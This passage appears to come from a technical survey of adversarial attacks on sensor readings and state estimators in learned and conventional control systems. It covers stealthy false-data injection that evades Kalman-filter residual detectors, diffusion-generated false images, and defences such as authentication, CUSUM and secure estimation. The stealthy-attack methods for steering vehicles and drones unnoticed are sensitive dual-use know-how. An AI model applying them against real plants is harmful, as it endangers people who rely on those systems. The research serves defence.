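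Three of the four attacks also choose each false reading separately, although the detector and denoiser have memory. Such attacks miss the slow, consistent pushes that do the most harm to a simple Kalman filter. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly argues that earlier attacks on robot policies overlook temporal dynamics and change every input indiscriminately.

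Later tests of other defences have been more thorough. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), which concerns a vision system that moves to get a better view, attacks the perception network, the movement policy and the whole pipeline in separate tests. It also approximates the gradient-blocking steps of rival defences and searches for the most effective value of a constant in the attack's objective. Without comparable tests of Xiong and colleagues' defence, the 28% is only a lower limit on the extra harm an informed attacker can do.

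### Cleaning the readings or coarsening them

Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, compared several defences under both kinds of attack. Their starting point is a bound on the reward that an attack can take away:

$$\text{lost reward} \;\le\; \zeta\,\max_{s}\;\max_{\|\tilde{s}-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|T_{\text{train}}(s) - T_{\text{test}}(\tilde{s})\|_2$$

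Here $s$ is the true state, $\tilde{s}$ the falsified one and $\zeta$ a constant. $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are whatever processing the input goes through before it reaches the policy, in training and in operation respectively. A denoiser makes the right-hand side small by recovering $s$ from $\tilde{s}$, and the policy is trained on unprocessed states. Quantisation coarsens the input in both training and operation, so $s$ and $\tilde{s}$ often become the same value.

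The researchers tried two kinds of quantisation. Rounding moves each input separately to the nearest point on a grid. Vector quantisation replaces the whole set of inputs with the nearest of 100,000 to 500,000 stored points, which the algorithm learns while it trains the policy. Their denoisers are autoencoders that process one state at a time, without memory. The table shows average returns under the attack that they rank as the strongest, a learned attack policy called PA-AD:

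| Defence | Ant, no attack | Ant, unaware attack | Ant, adaptive attack | Pendulum, no attack | Pendulum, unaware attack | Pendulum, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,859 | −962 | −962 | 1,000 | 188 | 188 |
| Variational denoiser | 5,957 | 1,646 | −150 | 1,000 | 534 | 121 |
| Rounding | 6,543 | 899 | 719 | 1,000 | 789 | 223 |
| Vector quantisation | 4,785 | 4,569 | 4,103 | 1,000 | 703 | 597 |

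On these two tasks, the denoiser loses most or all of its benefit once the attacker takes it into account. The same happened on Hopper, where the return fell from 1,704 to 1,097, close to the undefended 1,028. Luu and colleagues explain that the denoiser is also a neural network, so an attacker can exploit it in the same way as the policy. But on Walker2d the adaptive attack lowered the return only from 3,240 to 3,143, well above the undefended 1,782, and on a simulated reaching arm it had no additional effect. Either the denoiser protects the policy on those tasks or the adaptive attack again fell short of the worst case.

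Vector quantisation withstood the attacks best, but it reduced normal return by 30% on Ant, 13% on Walker2d, 6% on Hopper and not at all on the pendulum. Ant has 111 inputs, and in a space with that many dimensions even 500,000 stored points lie far apart. A change of 0.15 in each input therefore seldom changes which point is nearest, which protects the policy, but the filter also replaces different states with the same point, which lowers the return.

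Rounding protects the policy less than its results suggest. On Hopper, the grid points are 0.15 apart and ε is exactly half that, 0.075. Unless a reading lies exactly on a grid point, an attacker can push it past the nearest rounding boundary by changing it by 0.075. The rounded value then changes by 0.15, twice as much as the reading did. On Ant, ε is three times the grid spacing.

Part of the apparent protection may come from how researchers compute attacks. Most attack programs use the gradient of the policy's output to find a harmful change to the input, and quantisation rounds the input, which leaves no useful gradient. Luu and colleagues count this as a strength of quantisation, although the worst attack still exists and is only harder to find. Their adaptive attacks did pass gradients through the quantiser, but this requires an approximation, and a poor one would make the defence look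 stronger than it is.

Across Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the policy with vector quantisation had an average return of 4,216 over normal operation and all attacks, compared with 4,196 for an unfiltered policy trained to respond smoothly. The quantiser also increased the training time on Ant from 5.3 to 10.5 hours per million steps, and the time for 50 test episodes from 91 to 109.5 seconds. With a denoiser, the test episodes took 92.5 seconds.

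### Keeping track of what is possible

Falsified readings leave fewer possibilities open if the estimator also knows which states the plant could have reached. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, maintain a set $M_t$ of all states that are consistent with the readings so far:

$$M_{t+1} = \{\text{states reachable from } M_t \text{ with action } a_t\} \;\cap\; \{\text{states within } \varepsilon \text{ of the new reading}\}$$

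Suppose a vehicle on a straight track reports a position of 5.0 metres and an attacker can shift each reading by up to 1 metre. The vehicle is then somewhere between 4.0 and 6.0 metres. If it can only move forward, by at most 0.2 metres per step, its next position must be between 4.0 and 6.2. A second reading of 5.8 allows only positions from 4.8 to 6.8, which narrows the range to 4.8 to 6.2. As long as the attacker keeps to the limit, the true position stays within this range, however the attacker chooses the readings. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual model of partial observability assumes fixed probabilities for the readings and so cannot describe a worst-case attacker.

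The policy then picks the action with the best worst case over the set:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\,\min_{m\in M_t} Q(m,a)$$

where $Q(m,a)$ is the predicted future reward for action $a$ in state $m$. The rule applies in training as well as in operation. Unlike a certainty-equivalent policy, this one becomes more cautious when the set is large.

The exact set of possible states is too hard to compute for large problems. For numerical inputs, Sun and Zheng replace it with a recurrent network, trained on random attacks, that tracks many candidate states. These candidates are no longer guaranteed to include the true state. For video games, they use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from an image in small steps, to turn a falsified image into a plausible one.

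Their numerical test was a gridworld in which an agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb. Under a learned attack with a budget of 0.5, the ordinary policy scored −36 and the defended one 177. In the game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, every attack at the largest budget reduced the undefended policy to −21, while the version with the standard diffusion model scored at least 19.3. Two ablations separate the filter from the cautious policy:

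| Arrangement | Gridworld | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious choice of action, no filter | −71 | −21 |
| Filter in front of an ordinary policy | 46 | 18.8 |
| Filter with a cautious policy trained behind it | 176 | 19.3 |

In Pong, adding the filter to a finished policy was enough. The attacks changed individual pixels and produced images that the game could never show, so the diffusion model could usually recover the original. In the gridworld, most falsified positions are valid positions, so some uncertainty remains after filtering, and the policy has to allow for it. The gridworld averages come from only ten episodes and vary widely, but the gap is large. A plant with numerical sensors is more like the gridworld than Pong, because a water level that reads 1 cm too high is still a possible level.

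*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) uses a diffusion model to recover the current state for policies that learn from recorded data and so cannot practise against live attacks. It also tries to limit the build-up of errors over time. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), it resisted random noise and attacks similar to the opposite and Q-function attacks. But the user must set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and size of noise, and an attacker would not reveal the type and size in advance. Sun and Zheng, however, found that extra steps did no harm in their games.

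*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* also reports that DMBP needs the true initial state and underperforms when the readings contain lasting offsets. A separate forecasting step therefore removes the offset before DMBP cleans the reading. The scalar Kalman filter has a similar weakness.

Sun and Zheng did not try to manipulate the set of candidate states in any of their attacks. They describe developing an attack that does this as an open problem.

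### Plausible but false images

A year later, Sun and Zheng were part of a team that broke both diffusion defences with an attack called SHIFT. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the defences had looked strong because pixel noise rarely changes what an image shows. SHIFT assumes a fully informed attacker. It uses its own diffusion model to generate a realistic image of a different situation, chosen so that the policy's response will be harmful in the real situation.

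One version of the attack bases the false image on what really happened before. In a driving simulator, it removed pedestrians from a crossing and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. The other version bases each image on earlier false images, which creates an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing.

The table gives average rewards over ten runs for policies defended by DMBP, with the undefended and unattacked policy for comparison:

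| Task | No attack | False images based on the true past | False images based on an imaginary past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −184.8 | −302.0 |
| Driving simulator | 40.3 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Sun and Zheng's earlier defence scored between 28.5 and 30.8 in Freeway against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but against SHIFT it scored 21.8 with a true past and 10.6 with an imaginary one. The imaginary past made the policy choose a different action in 51% of steps, compared with 3 to 10% for the pixel attacks.

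An anomaly detector also scored SHIFT's images as more normal than images attacked with slight pixel noise, with a reconstruction error of about 1.0 against at least 3.4. But SHIFT uses the same kind of detector to refine its images, so this comparison is biased towards SHIFT. A detector that the attacker hadn't anticipated might detect them better.

SHIFT is not limited to the budget ε that earlier defences were built for, and no filter can recover a pedestrian who is missing from all its inputs. The researchers identify two weaknesses that a defender could use. A pedestrian who vanishes between two images breaks the continuity of the scene. An imaginary drive is self-consistent but far from reality, so a single trustworthy image would expose it. The second weakness is a reason to include at least one sensor that the attacker can't reach.

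### A drone policy trained with knowledge of the attacks

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses information about attacks during training that is unavailable in flight. A simulator adds errors to a drone's sensor readings, and a first encoder network, the teacher, receives these falsified readings along with which sensor is under attack, by how much and for how long. The teacher combines these inputs into a code of 20 numbers with a measure of uncertainty. The policy trains only on this code, not on the raw readings.

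A second network, the student, then learns to produce the same code from the last 200 sets of readings, without being told about the attack. Its training minimises

$$\|l_t - \bar{l}_t\|^2 + \|a(l_t) - a(\bar{l}_t)\|^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$$

where $l_t$ is the student's code, $\bar{l}_t$ the teacher's and $a(\cdot)$ the policy's action. The last term penalises mistakes about the type of attack. The middle term gives most weight to errors that would change the action. In flight, the drone uses only the student and the unchanged policy.

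Under attacks on its satellite positioning or gyroscope, a policy without an encoder crashed every time. A hybrid controller that switches between a learned policy and a conventional one succeeded in 30 to 62% of missions, depending on the sensor. The closest competitor was RARL, which trains a policy against an adversary:

| Attack | RARL: success | RARL: crashes | ARMOR: success | ARMOR: crashes |
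|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 82% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| Gyroscope | 78% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Slowly growing position error | 63% | 18% | 81% | 0% |
| Gyroscope, after training on positioning attacks only | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Positioning, after training on gyroscope attacks only | 5% | 70% | 70% | 5% |

ARMOR's advantage was small against familiar attacks and large against unfamiliar ones. It also reached a similar reward in about half as many training steps. When there was no attack, it performed as well as the policy without an encoder.

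Slow attacks were harder for ARMOR too. The drone's average position error was 0.1 metres under the ordinary positioning attack and 3.2 metres when the false offset grew gradually. A mission counts as successful if the drone finishes within 5 metres of its goal, so the 81% success rate includes flights that ended well off target. An offset that grows very slowly would change little within the student's window of 200 readings and might do even more harm.

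The false readings followed preset patterns of drift, oscillation or random error. None were computed against the encoder or even the policy, so ARMOR's results don't show how it performs under adaptive attacks. The comparison with the policy without an encoder also doesn't show what caused the improvement, because the encoder adds both memory and training on labelled attacks. A policy with memory alone might have achieved part of the improvement.

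### No direct test of a Kalman filter

No one appears to have published an experiment that put a Kalman filter in front of a deep policy and attacked the two together. Gupta and Yang describe Kalman filtering as a way to correct falsified measurements when the model is known, but they tested only their learned observer. One reason may be that the simulated walking robots already report their positions and velocities, which leaves a Kalman filter little to estimate.

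Computing the attack should be easier than it was for Xiong and colleagues. A linear Kalman filter contains no randomness, rounding or threshold, so the attacker can compute exact gradients through it. The filter has memory, so the attacker would have to choose many readings together. If the earlier scalar example is a good guide, a Kalman filter would look like a strong defence against many unaware attacks but a much weaker one against adaptive attacks.

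A convincing experiment would let the attacker choose between rapidly changing and constant falsifications, and would include an unfiltered policy with memory for comparison.

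## Attacks designed to mislead the estimator

If an attacker's false readings lead the estimator to the wrong state, even a policy that responds correctly to its input will drive the plant to the wrong place, so the attacker does not have to exploit the policy network. The estimator has memory, so small errors can accumulate. It also checks each reading against a model of the plant, but an attacker who knows or learns that model can send false readings that fit it and therefore look normal.

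### False readings that fit together

The simplest case is an estimator without memory. A power grid's control centre collects readings from many meters and finds the grid state, mainly voltages, that best fits them. In a linearised model the readings are $y = Hx + v$, where $x$ and $H$ mean the same as in the Kalman filter and $v$ is meter noise. The centre checks the residual, the difference between the actual readings and those the best-fitting state would produce. A faulty meter's reading is usually inconsistent with the others, which makes the residual large.

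In 2009 Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that this check can miss a coordinated falsification completely. Suppose the false part of the readings is $Hc$, the pattern that a genuine change of $c$ in the state would produce. Then

$$y + Hc = H(x + c) + v$$

The falsified readings are exactly what the grid would produce in state $x + c$. The estimate shifts by $c$ but the residual stays the same, so lowering the alarm threshold would not help detect the attack.

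For example, suppose two meters measure 3 and 5 units of power flowing into a junction, and a third measures the total, 8. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 4, the three readings no longer add up. If the attacker also changes the total to 9, they add up again, and the control centre has no reason to suspect any of the meters.

The attacker needs write access to every meter that the faked change would affect, and at least partial knowledge of $H$. Ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) point out in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* that the attacker needs to know only the set of patterns that $H$ can produce, and can learn that set from recordings of normal operation.

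### Staying undetected from step to step

A Kalman filter also compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier ones, so a false shift that fits at one step may not fit at the next. To go completely unnoticed, the shift has to grow, persist or shrink as a genuine one would. A constant false shift in a vehicle's position on a flat road keeps fitting the model, because a vehicle that had really moved would stay in its new position. The same kind of shift in the level of a draining tank does not fit, because the model predicts that any excess will drain away.

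In 2010 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli worked out when an attacker can make the estimation error arbitrarily large while keeping the alarm rate almost normal. Their result concerns modes, which are patterns of deviation that grow or shrink by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue, at each step. In the earlier scalar example, the eigenvalue is $a$. A linear plant with a Kalman filter is vulnerable to such an attack if and only if it has an unstable mode and the attacker controls every sensor that responds to that mode, according to *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues, 2021).

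Hashemi and colleagues distinguish two ways of avoiding detection. A zero-alarm attack keeps every innovation below the detector's threshold. This also stops the usual false alarms, and an operator might notice their absence. With 18 false alarms an hour, as in the earlier two-sensor example, the chance of an hour without any is about one in 70 million.

A hidden attack instead keeps the alarm rate at its usual level. The detector registers only whether an innovation exceeds the threshold, so whenever the usual rate leaves room for an alarm, the attacker can make the innovation as large as they like. Hashemi and colleagues therefore could not put a finite limit on the states a hidden attack might reach. Both kinds of attack assume an attacker who knows the plant model and the filter and can read and overwrite every sensor.

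### Why the plant's stability decides the damage

The earlier calculations for the scalar filter capped the change to each reading at ε. Under that cap, the filter corrects part of its error at every step, so the error settles. A stealthy attacker has to limit the innovation instead, so the false part of the readings may keep growing.

Suppose the attacker shifts every innovation by the same small amount $s$. The filter multiplies this by its gain and so adds $c = Ks$ to the estimate at each step, while the prediction multiplies the accumulated error by $a$. The innovation stays small however large the error becomes, so the filter never corrects it. After $k$ steps the prediction is wrong by

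$$c\,(a + a^2 + \dots + a^k)$$

ud din and colleagues prove the general version for any single mode of a linear plant. The formula gives these errors:

| Eigenvalue | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9c | 9.0c | 9.0c |
| 1 | 10c | 50c | 100c |
| 1.1 | 17.5c | 1,280c | about 152,000c |

On the stable plant the error never exceeds $9c$. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, prove a similar bound for zero-alarm attacks on any stable linear plant and note that the error can grow indefinitely on an unstable one.

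The error on stable modes is limited, but it can still do harm. Ud din and colleagues call it negligible, but whether it is depends on $c$. In the scalar example with $a = 0.9$ and a 1% false-alarm rate, a zero-alarm attack can shift each innovation by almost 2.6 standard deviations. The prediction is then wrong by about 1.0, more than four times the standard deviation of the state.

The sources disagree about whether a detector can catch an attack on an unstable mode. Ud din and colleagues argue that it can, because the false part of the readings has to grow geometrically. However, the detector receives only the sum of the true reading and the false part. As the true state diverges, the false part grows in the opposite direction, so the sum stays close to the prediction. Murguia and Ruths' analysis and a simulated pendulum described below both support the view that such an attack can stay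 hidden. The attack would end when the plant reached a physical limit, but the damage would already be done.

An attacker with full access can do better than a constant shift by giving the innovations exactly the statistics of ordinary noise while making them unrelated to the plant. No detector that examines only the innovations could identify this attack. For the scalar filter, 50 steps of it would raise the standard deviation of the estimation error from 0.21 to 0.25 with $a = 0.9$, from 0.31 to 1.05 with $a = 1$, and from 0.45 to about 84 with $a = 1.1$.

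Some attackers may want a particular outcome, not just a large error. Chen, Kar and Moura (2016), in *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who wants to move a plant to a chosen state while limiting the probability of detection. This attacker may be able to falsify actuator commands as well as sensor readings. Tampering with a command normally makes the innovations grow, but an attacker who also controls the right sensors can hide this. If the attack must leave the innovations unchanged, the best strategy is a linear feedback rule based on the attacker's own estimate of the state. The paper illustrates the method on a model of a remotely controlled helicopter.

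### A late collision warning

In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) attacked a filter that combines camera and radar readings to track the car ahead. The system shows a red warning when the estimated distance is too short for the estimated closing speed. The attacker knows the filter's parameters and can alter only the camera readings.

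In the main scenario, a car travels at 27 metres per second behind one travelling at 17. Without an attack, the simulated driver responds 1.2 seconds after the first red warning and starts braking 14.6 metres from the car ahead. Braking takes 12.8 metres, so the cars do not collide. The attack replaces the first ten red warnings with green ones, which delays the first red warning by half a second. The driver then starts braking at 9.6 metres, too late to avoid a collision. In a second scenario, false red warnings make the driver brake for no reason, and a distracted driver seven metres behind runs into the car. The researchers calculated both collisions from the recorded distances and a simple model of the driver.

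Planning ahead helped the attacker because the filter's estimates depend on past readings. An attacker who began 1.25 seconds before the first red warning was due suppressed all ten red warnings without changing any earlier warning, while one who waited until it was due suppressed only nine. A cruder attack that always pushed the readings as far as possible also suppressed all ten if it began early, but it changed nearly every earlier warning too.

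The attack required large changes to the readings. It suppressed all ten warnings when it could change a reading by up to 18 metres or metres per second, four when the limit was 16, and none when it was 14. The experiment had no residual detector, only limits on plausible distances and speeds. A residual detector would probably have flagged changes this large, so the experiment shows how an estimation error can cause a crash but gives little evidence about whether the attack would go undetected.

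### Neural networks that learn to attack a filter

Khazraei and colleagues studied a system with a detector. They trained neural networks to falsify the sensor readings sent to an extended Kalman filter, rewarding large estimation errors and penalising large innovations. The attacker needs access to the system or a copy of it during training. In operation, both types of network receive sensor readings, and one also receives the filter's latest estimate.

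They compared these networks with an older method that uses a linear approximation of the plant. The table gives the share of 100 simulated attacks that reached each outcome while keeping the alarm rate within its normal 1%, using the networks with the longest training:

| Outcome | Linear method | Network with access to estimates | Network with readings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum tilts by more than 45 degrees | 14% | 100% | 100% |
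| Pendulum falls completely | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Car ends up 10 metres from the lane centre | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| Drone's estimation error reaches 0.5 | 62% | 100% | 93% |
| Drone's estimation error reaches 5 | 0% | 86% | 68% |
| Drone's estimation error reaches 9 | 0% | 53% | 43% |

The linear method fails at larger deviations because its approximation holds only near the operating point. Nonlinearity therefore gives some protection against simple attacks, but little against an attacker who can train a network on the system. The attacker falsified every sensor on the pendulum and the drone, but one position reading on the car stayed genuine.

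The error that the attacker added to the readings grew steadily during these attacks, so a policy that performs well when that error is limited to a small budget ε may have no protection against them.

The researchers also tested the networks in a driving simulator, where they falsified only the satellite positions. They trained the networks on a simple route at 100 readings a second, then tested them on other routes and, in one test, at 120 readings a second. In the examples they show, the car left its route and hit an obstacle, and the innovations rose sharply only at the impact. They do not give a success rate for the simulator.

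Satellite positioning is a likely target because an attacker can transmit false signals without breaking into the vehicle's network. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen and colleagues tested a spoofing attack on localisation software for self-driving cars that combines satellite positions with other sensors. On recorded sensor data, it pushed the estimated position far enough to send a car off the road in more than 90% of attempts, despite the other sensors. Khazraei and colleagues note that this attack used a linearised model, which they expect to fail further from the operating point.

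### An attack without a plant model

ud din and colleagues removed the need for a model or a copy of the system. In October 2026 they reported an attack network trained only on recordings of normal operation. It does not use the plant's equations, the filter's gain or the detector's threshold. The attacker still needs long recordings, the ability to overwrite a sensor's messages, and driving conditions similar to the recorded ones.

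The first test simulated an electric car changing lanes at 20 kilometres per hour, with an extended Kalman filter and a conventional linear-quadratic controller. The attacker falsified only the car's sideways position reading. The car strayed up to 2.51 metres and spent 3.37 seconds outside its lane, which extended 0.9 metres to either side. The residual detector's alarm rate was 0.7% during the attack, compared with 0.9% normally.

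When the network's memory was removed, the attack produced huge errors but also frequent alarms. When the network had no access to the genuine readings from the other sensors, the attack went undetected but moved the car by only 0.83 metres, so the car stayed in its lane.

In the second test, a real-time computer simulated a truck under cruise control on a hilly road and communicated over a real vehicle data bus. The truck's speed departed from normal by up to 7.7 kilometres per hour, and 0.43% of the readings exceeded the detector's threshold. The researchers also tested the network on recordings from a real truck, but those could not show how the vehicle would have responded.

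The results support the claim that the attack evaded further intrusion detectors for only two of the five tested. Each detector had been set to flag 1% of normal samples. The two that monitored only the falsified sensor flagged 0.1% of the attack samples, while the three that compared several sensors flagged 23 to 28%. Those three missed most individual samples, but an alarm rate more than 20 times the normal one would very likely be noticed before long.

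### None of the attacked controllers was a learned policy

All of these experiments used conventional controllers, such as the LQG controller in Chen and colleagues' helicopter, except the collision-warning experiment, which simulated a human driver responding to the warnings. The only neural networks were those the attackers used and those that processed camera images, so these experiments provide no direct evidence about a filter in front of a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

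Much of the theory should still apply to a learned policy. On a linear plant with a known model, the control actions cancel out of the estimation error, so the same false readings cause the same error whichever controller uses the estimate. A policy that holds the estimate at its target therefore holds the real plant off target by the size of the error. Training the policy to respond smoothly does not correct this, because the error is persistent and can be large.

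A neural policy could also make these attacks more damaging, because an attacker who knows the policy could steer the estimate towards states where the network responds badly. This would combine an attack on the estimator with the adaptive attacks described in the previous section. A nonlinear plant complicates this further, because an extended Kalman filter's gain depends on the states the policy visits.

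### Sensors that the attacker cannot falsify

Protecting a few sensors can rule out undetectable attacks if those sensors measure the right things. In the example with three power meters, protecting the meters on both lines leaves the attacker only the total, and changing that alone causes a visible mismatch. If only the first line's meter is protected, the attacker can still change the second line's reading and the total together. In general, an attacker cannot falsify a static estimate undetected when the protected readings are enough to determine the whole state by themselves. This requires at least as many protected readings as state variables.

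A dynamic estimator can work with fewer protected sensors. Its error stays bounded if every unstable mode affects at least one protected sensor, a condition given by Mo and Sinopoli. The error may still be large, and the designer has to know which modes are unstable.

Adding sensors does not help if they measure something other than the falsified quantity. In Ud Din and colleagues' lane test, two of the three sensors were genuine, but they measured the car's heading and turning rate. A car one metre left of centre can have the same heading as a car in the centre of the lane. The sideways position accumulates over time, like a mode with an eigenvalue of 1, and only the falsified sensor measured it directly.

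Extra readings help only if the system compares them. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the camera and radar both measured the distance and speed of the car ahead, but the attack falsified only the camera readings. These showed the car pulling away, while the radar showed it getting closer at about 10 metres per second. The filter blended the two, although comparing them directly would have exposed the conflict.

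### Authenticating some of the messages

If the attacker is on the network between sensor and estimator, the sensor can protect its readings by attaching a cryptographic authentication code, which the attacker cannot forge without the secret key. Authenticating every message may overload a vehicle's network. The basic version of a common vehicle data bus carries only 64 bits of data per message, so the code may need separate messages.

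Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that occasional authentication of sensor messages on linear plants keeps the estimation error bounded unless the attacker gives up stealth. This holds even if the attacker can falsify every sensor between authentications and knows the schedule. If the error has grown large, a genuine reading produces a large innovation, so the attacker has to keep the error small to avoid detection at the next check. In three automotive case studies, control performance stayed satisfactory with fewer than 10% of messages authenticated.

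The interval between checks matters most on unstable plants, where the error grows fastest, so the designer has to base the schedule on the plant's dynamics and the largest acceptable error.

Authentication confirms which device sent a message, but not whether the measurement was true. A satellite receiver that picks up a false signal will attach a valid authentication code to a false position. The same problem arises if someone heats a temperature sensor or takes over the sensor's computer. Protection against these attacks requires physical security or other sensors.

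### Estimators that outvote false sensors

Secure estimation assumes that some sensor readings are false but does not require knowing which ones. It looks for a state that agrees with as many sensors as possible and ignores the rest. Suppose five sensors measure the same water level. Three correctly report 6 centimetres, and an attacker makes the other two report 8. An average gives 6.8, while a secure estimator gives 6. If the attacker makes a third sensor report 8, the secure estimator gives 8.

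When the sensors measure different quantities, counting votes is not enough. If up to $q$ sensors may be false, the state must be recoverable from the sensors that remain after removing any $2q$ of them. Otherwise, two different states could each agree with all but $q$ of the readings. Even with ideal sensors, $q$ must therefore be less than half the total. Jovanov and Pajic similarly say that secure estimators require at least half of the sensors to be free from tampering.

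This condition is hard for a small machine to meet. A drone may have one satellite receiver and one barometer, and removing either can make part of its state impossible to recover. Large plants have more sensors, but those sensors often share a network, so a single intrusion could affect most of them.

The search for the false sensors can also take too long for a fast control loop. If nine of 20 sensors are false, there are 167,960 possible combinations, although practical methods avoid trying every one. Because sensors are noisy, the estimator also has to tolerate small disagreements between genuine ones, and an attacker can keep each false reading within that tolerance.

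### Detectors that test more than the size of one innovation

A cumulative detector, known as CUSUM, looks for innovations that are slightly too large for a long time. Using the same statistic $z_k$ as the chi-squared detector, it keeps a running total:

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, then resets the total to zero. The average of $z_k$ without an attack equals the number of sensors, so the constant $b$ must be larger than that number, or the total would climb even when there is no attack.

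Murguia and Ruths compared the two detectors under zero-alarm attacks. In the long run, the chi-squared detector allows an error bound $\sqrt{\alpha/b}$ times as large as the other detector does, where α is the chi-squared threshold. For two sensors, false-alarm rates between 1 and 10%, and $b$ close to its minimum of 2, this ratio is between 1.5 and 2.1, although the paper describes it as at least two. In the paper's simulation of a chemical reactor with three temperature and concentration sensors, $b$ was larger and the ratio was 1.28.

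CUSUM's full tolerance is also harder to exploit, because the attacker has to know the current total, which the system does not transmit. But on an unstable plant, CUSUM only reduces $c$. The error still grows by the same factor at each step, so the attacker needs a little more time to do the same damage.

A detector could also look for innovations that are too small. Ordinary noise from three sensors should give an average $z_k$ of 3. In ud din and colleagues' lane test, the average fell from 3.01 to 2.21 during the attack, and they interpret the low value as a sign of stealth. If the innovations are independent, that fall is about 19 standard errors over the 3.37 seconds that the car spent outside its lane, with a reading every millisecond. A test that flagged averages either well above or well below 3 would probably have detected the attack. An attacker who knew of this test could add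 realistic noise to the false readings.

Statistics limit how quickly any detector can respond. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, study attacks disguised as natural disturbances, but the inequality they use also covers false readings. For any detector,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) + P(\text{missed attack}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{D/2}$$

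where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the observed data differ statistically from normal data. If an attacker shifts each innovation by a fifth of a standard deviation, $D$ is 0.02 times the number of steps. After 50 steps, the two error probabilities must still add up to at least 0.29. In the scalar example with $a = 1.1$, the prediction would by then be wrong by about 59 times the standard deviation of the sensor noise. A detector might catch such an attack in time, but on this plant no detector can do so reliably.

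Lower thresholds would speed up detection but cause more false alarms, which are a particular problem in grid control. Another option is to add a small secret signal to the control actions and check that the readings respond to it. This exposes an attacker who replays old recordings, because the recordings contain the response to a different signal. The signal also disturbs the plant slightly, and an attacker who can observe the actions and simulate the plant might reproduce the correct response.

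### A detector for a learned policy

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses an agent that has learned to control a plant by reinforcement and has no model for predicting readings. An attacker observes the plant for a while, learns a model of it, and then sends the agent fake states generated with that model while steering the real plant elsewhere.

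Their detector uses what the agent has already learned. The agent has an estimate $\hat{Q}(i,j)$ of the total future reward after taking action $j$ in state $i$. If the estimate is accurate, it should equal the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value $\gamma\hat{V}$ of the next state, on average. The detector therefore calculates

$$d = \hat{Q}(i,j) - r - \gamma\hat{V}(\text{next state})$$

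at every step and averages the results for each pair of state and action. In normal operation these averages stay within $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the agent's error in $Q$. If the attacker's model produces the wrong mixture of next states, the averages shift, even when each invented state looks plausible.

Detection without false alarms is guaranteed in the long run if

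$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest shift in value that the attacker's modelling errors cause in any pair of state and action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a possible error of 0.5 in $Q$, that shift must exceed 1.99. The agent therefore has to know its environment better than the attacker does. Rani and Franceschetti also prove that the training time the agent needs grows in proportion to the time the attacker spends observing.

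The guarantee is fragile because it depends on $\Phi_{\min}$, the smallest shift over all pairs of state and action. If the attacker's model is correct for even one pair, $\Phi_{\min}$ is zero and the guarantee disappears, although the detector may still respond to other pairs. The detector also cannot distinguish between different mixtures of next states that have the same average value. The theory covers agents that directly observe one of a finite number of states, so it does not yet apply to a policy behind a Kalman filter. It also requires many visits to each pair of state and action, and an unstable plant may fail long before the averages settle.

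## Formal guarantees for estimator and policy together

Sun and Zheng's policy acts on the worst case among many candidate states, but the true state may not be among them. A formal guarantee requires a set that contains every state consistent with the reading and the perturbation budget ε, and an action that is safe in all of those states. As long as the attacker stays within ε and the model is right, that action is safe whichever false reading the attacker chooses.

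### From a reading to a safe action

In the upper water tank, for example, each volt at the pump adds 0.24 cm between readings. Suppose the tank overflows at 10 cm and at least 0.3 cm drains out between readings. The sensor reports 8.6 cm, and an attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.5 cm. If we ignore ordinary noise, the true level is between 8.1 and 9.1 cm.

The policy requests 6 volts, which would add 1.44 cm. From the reported level, the water would rise to 9.74 cm at most. From the highest possible level, it could rise to 10.24 cm and overflow. The highest voltage that is safe for every possible level is

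$$\frac{10 - 9.1 + 0.3}{0.24} = 5 \text{ volts}$$

so the system sends 5 volts to the pump instead of 6. If the reading was genuine, the tank just fills a little more slowly. But if the attacker had shifted the reading by 0.8 cm, the true level would be 9.4 cm, and even 5 volts could raise it to 10.3 cm. The guarantee depends entirely on the budget.

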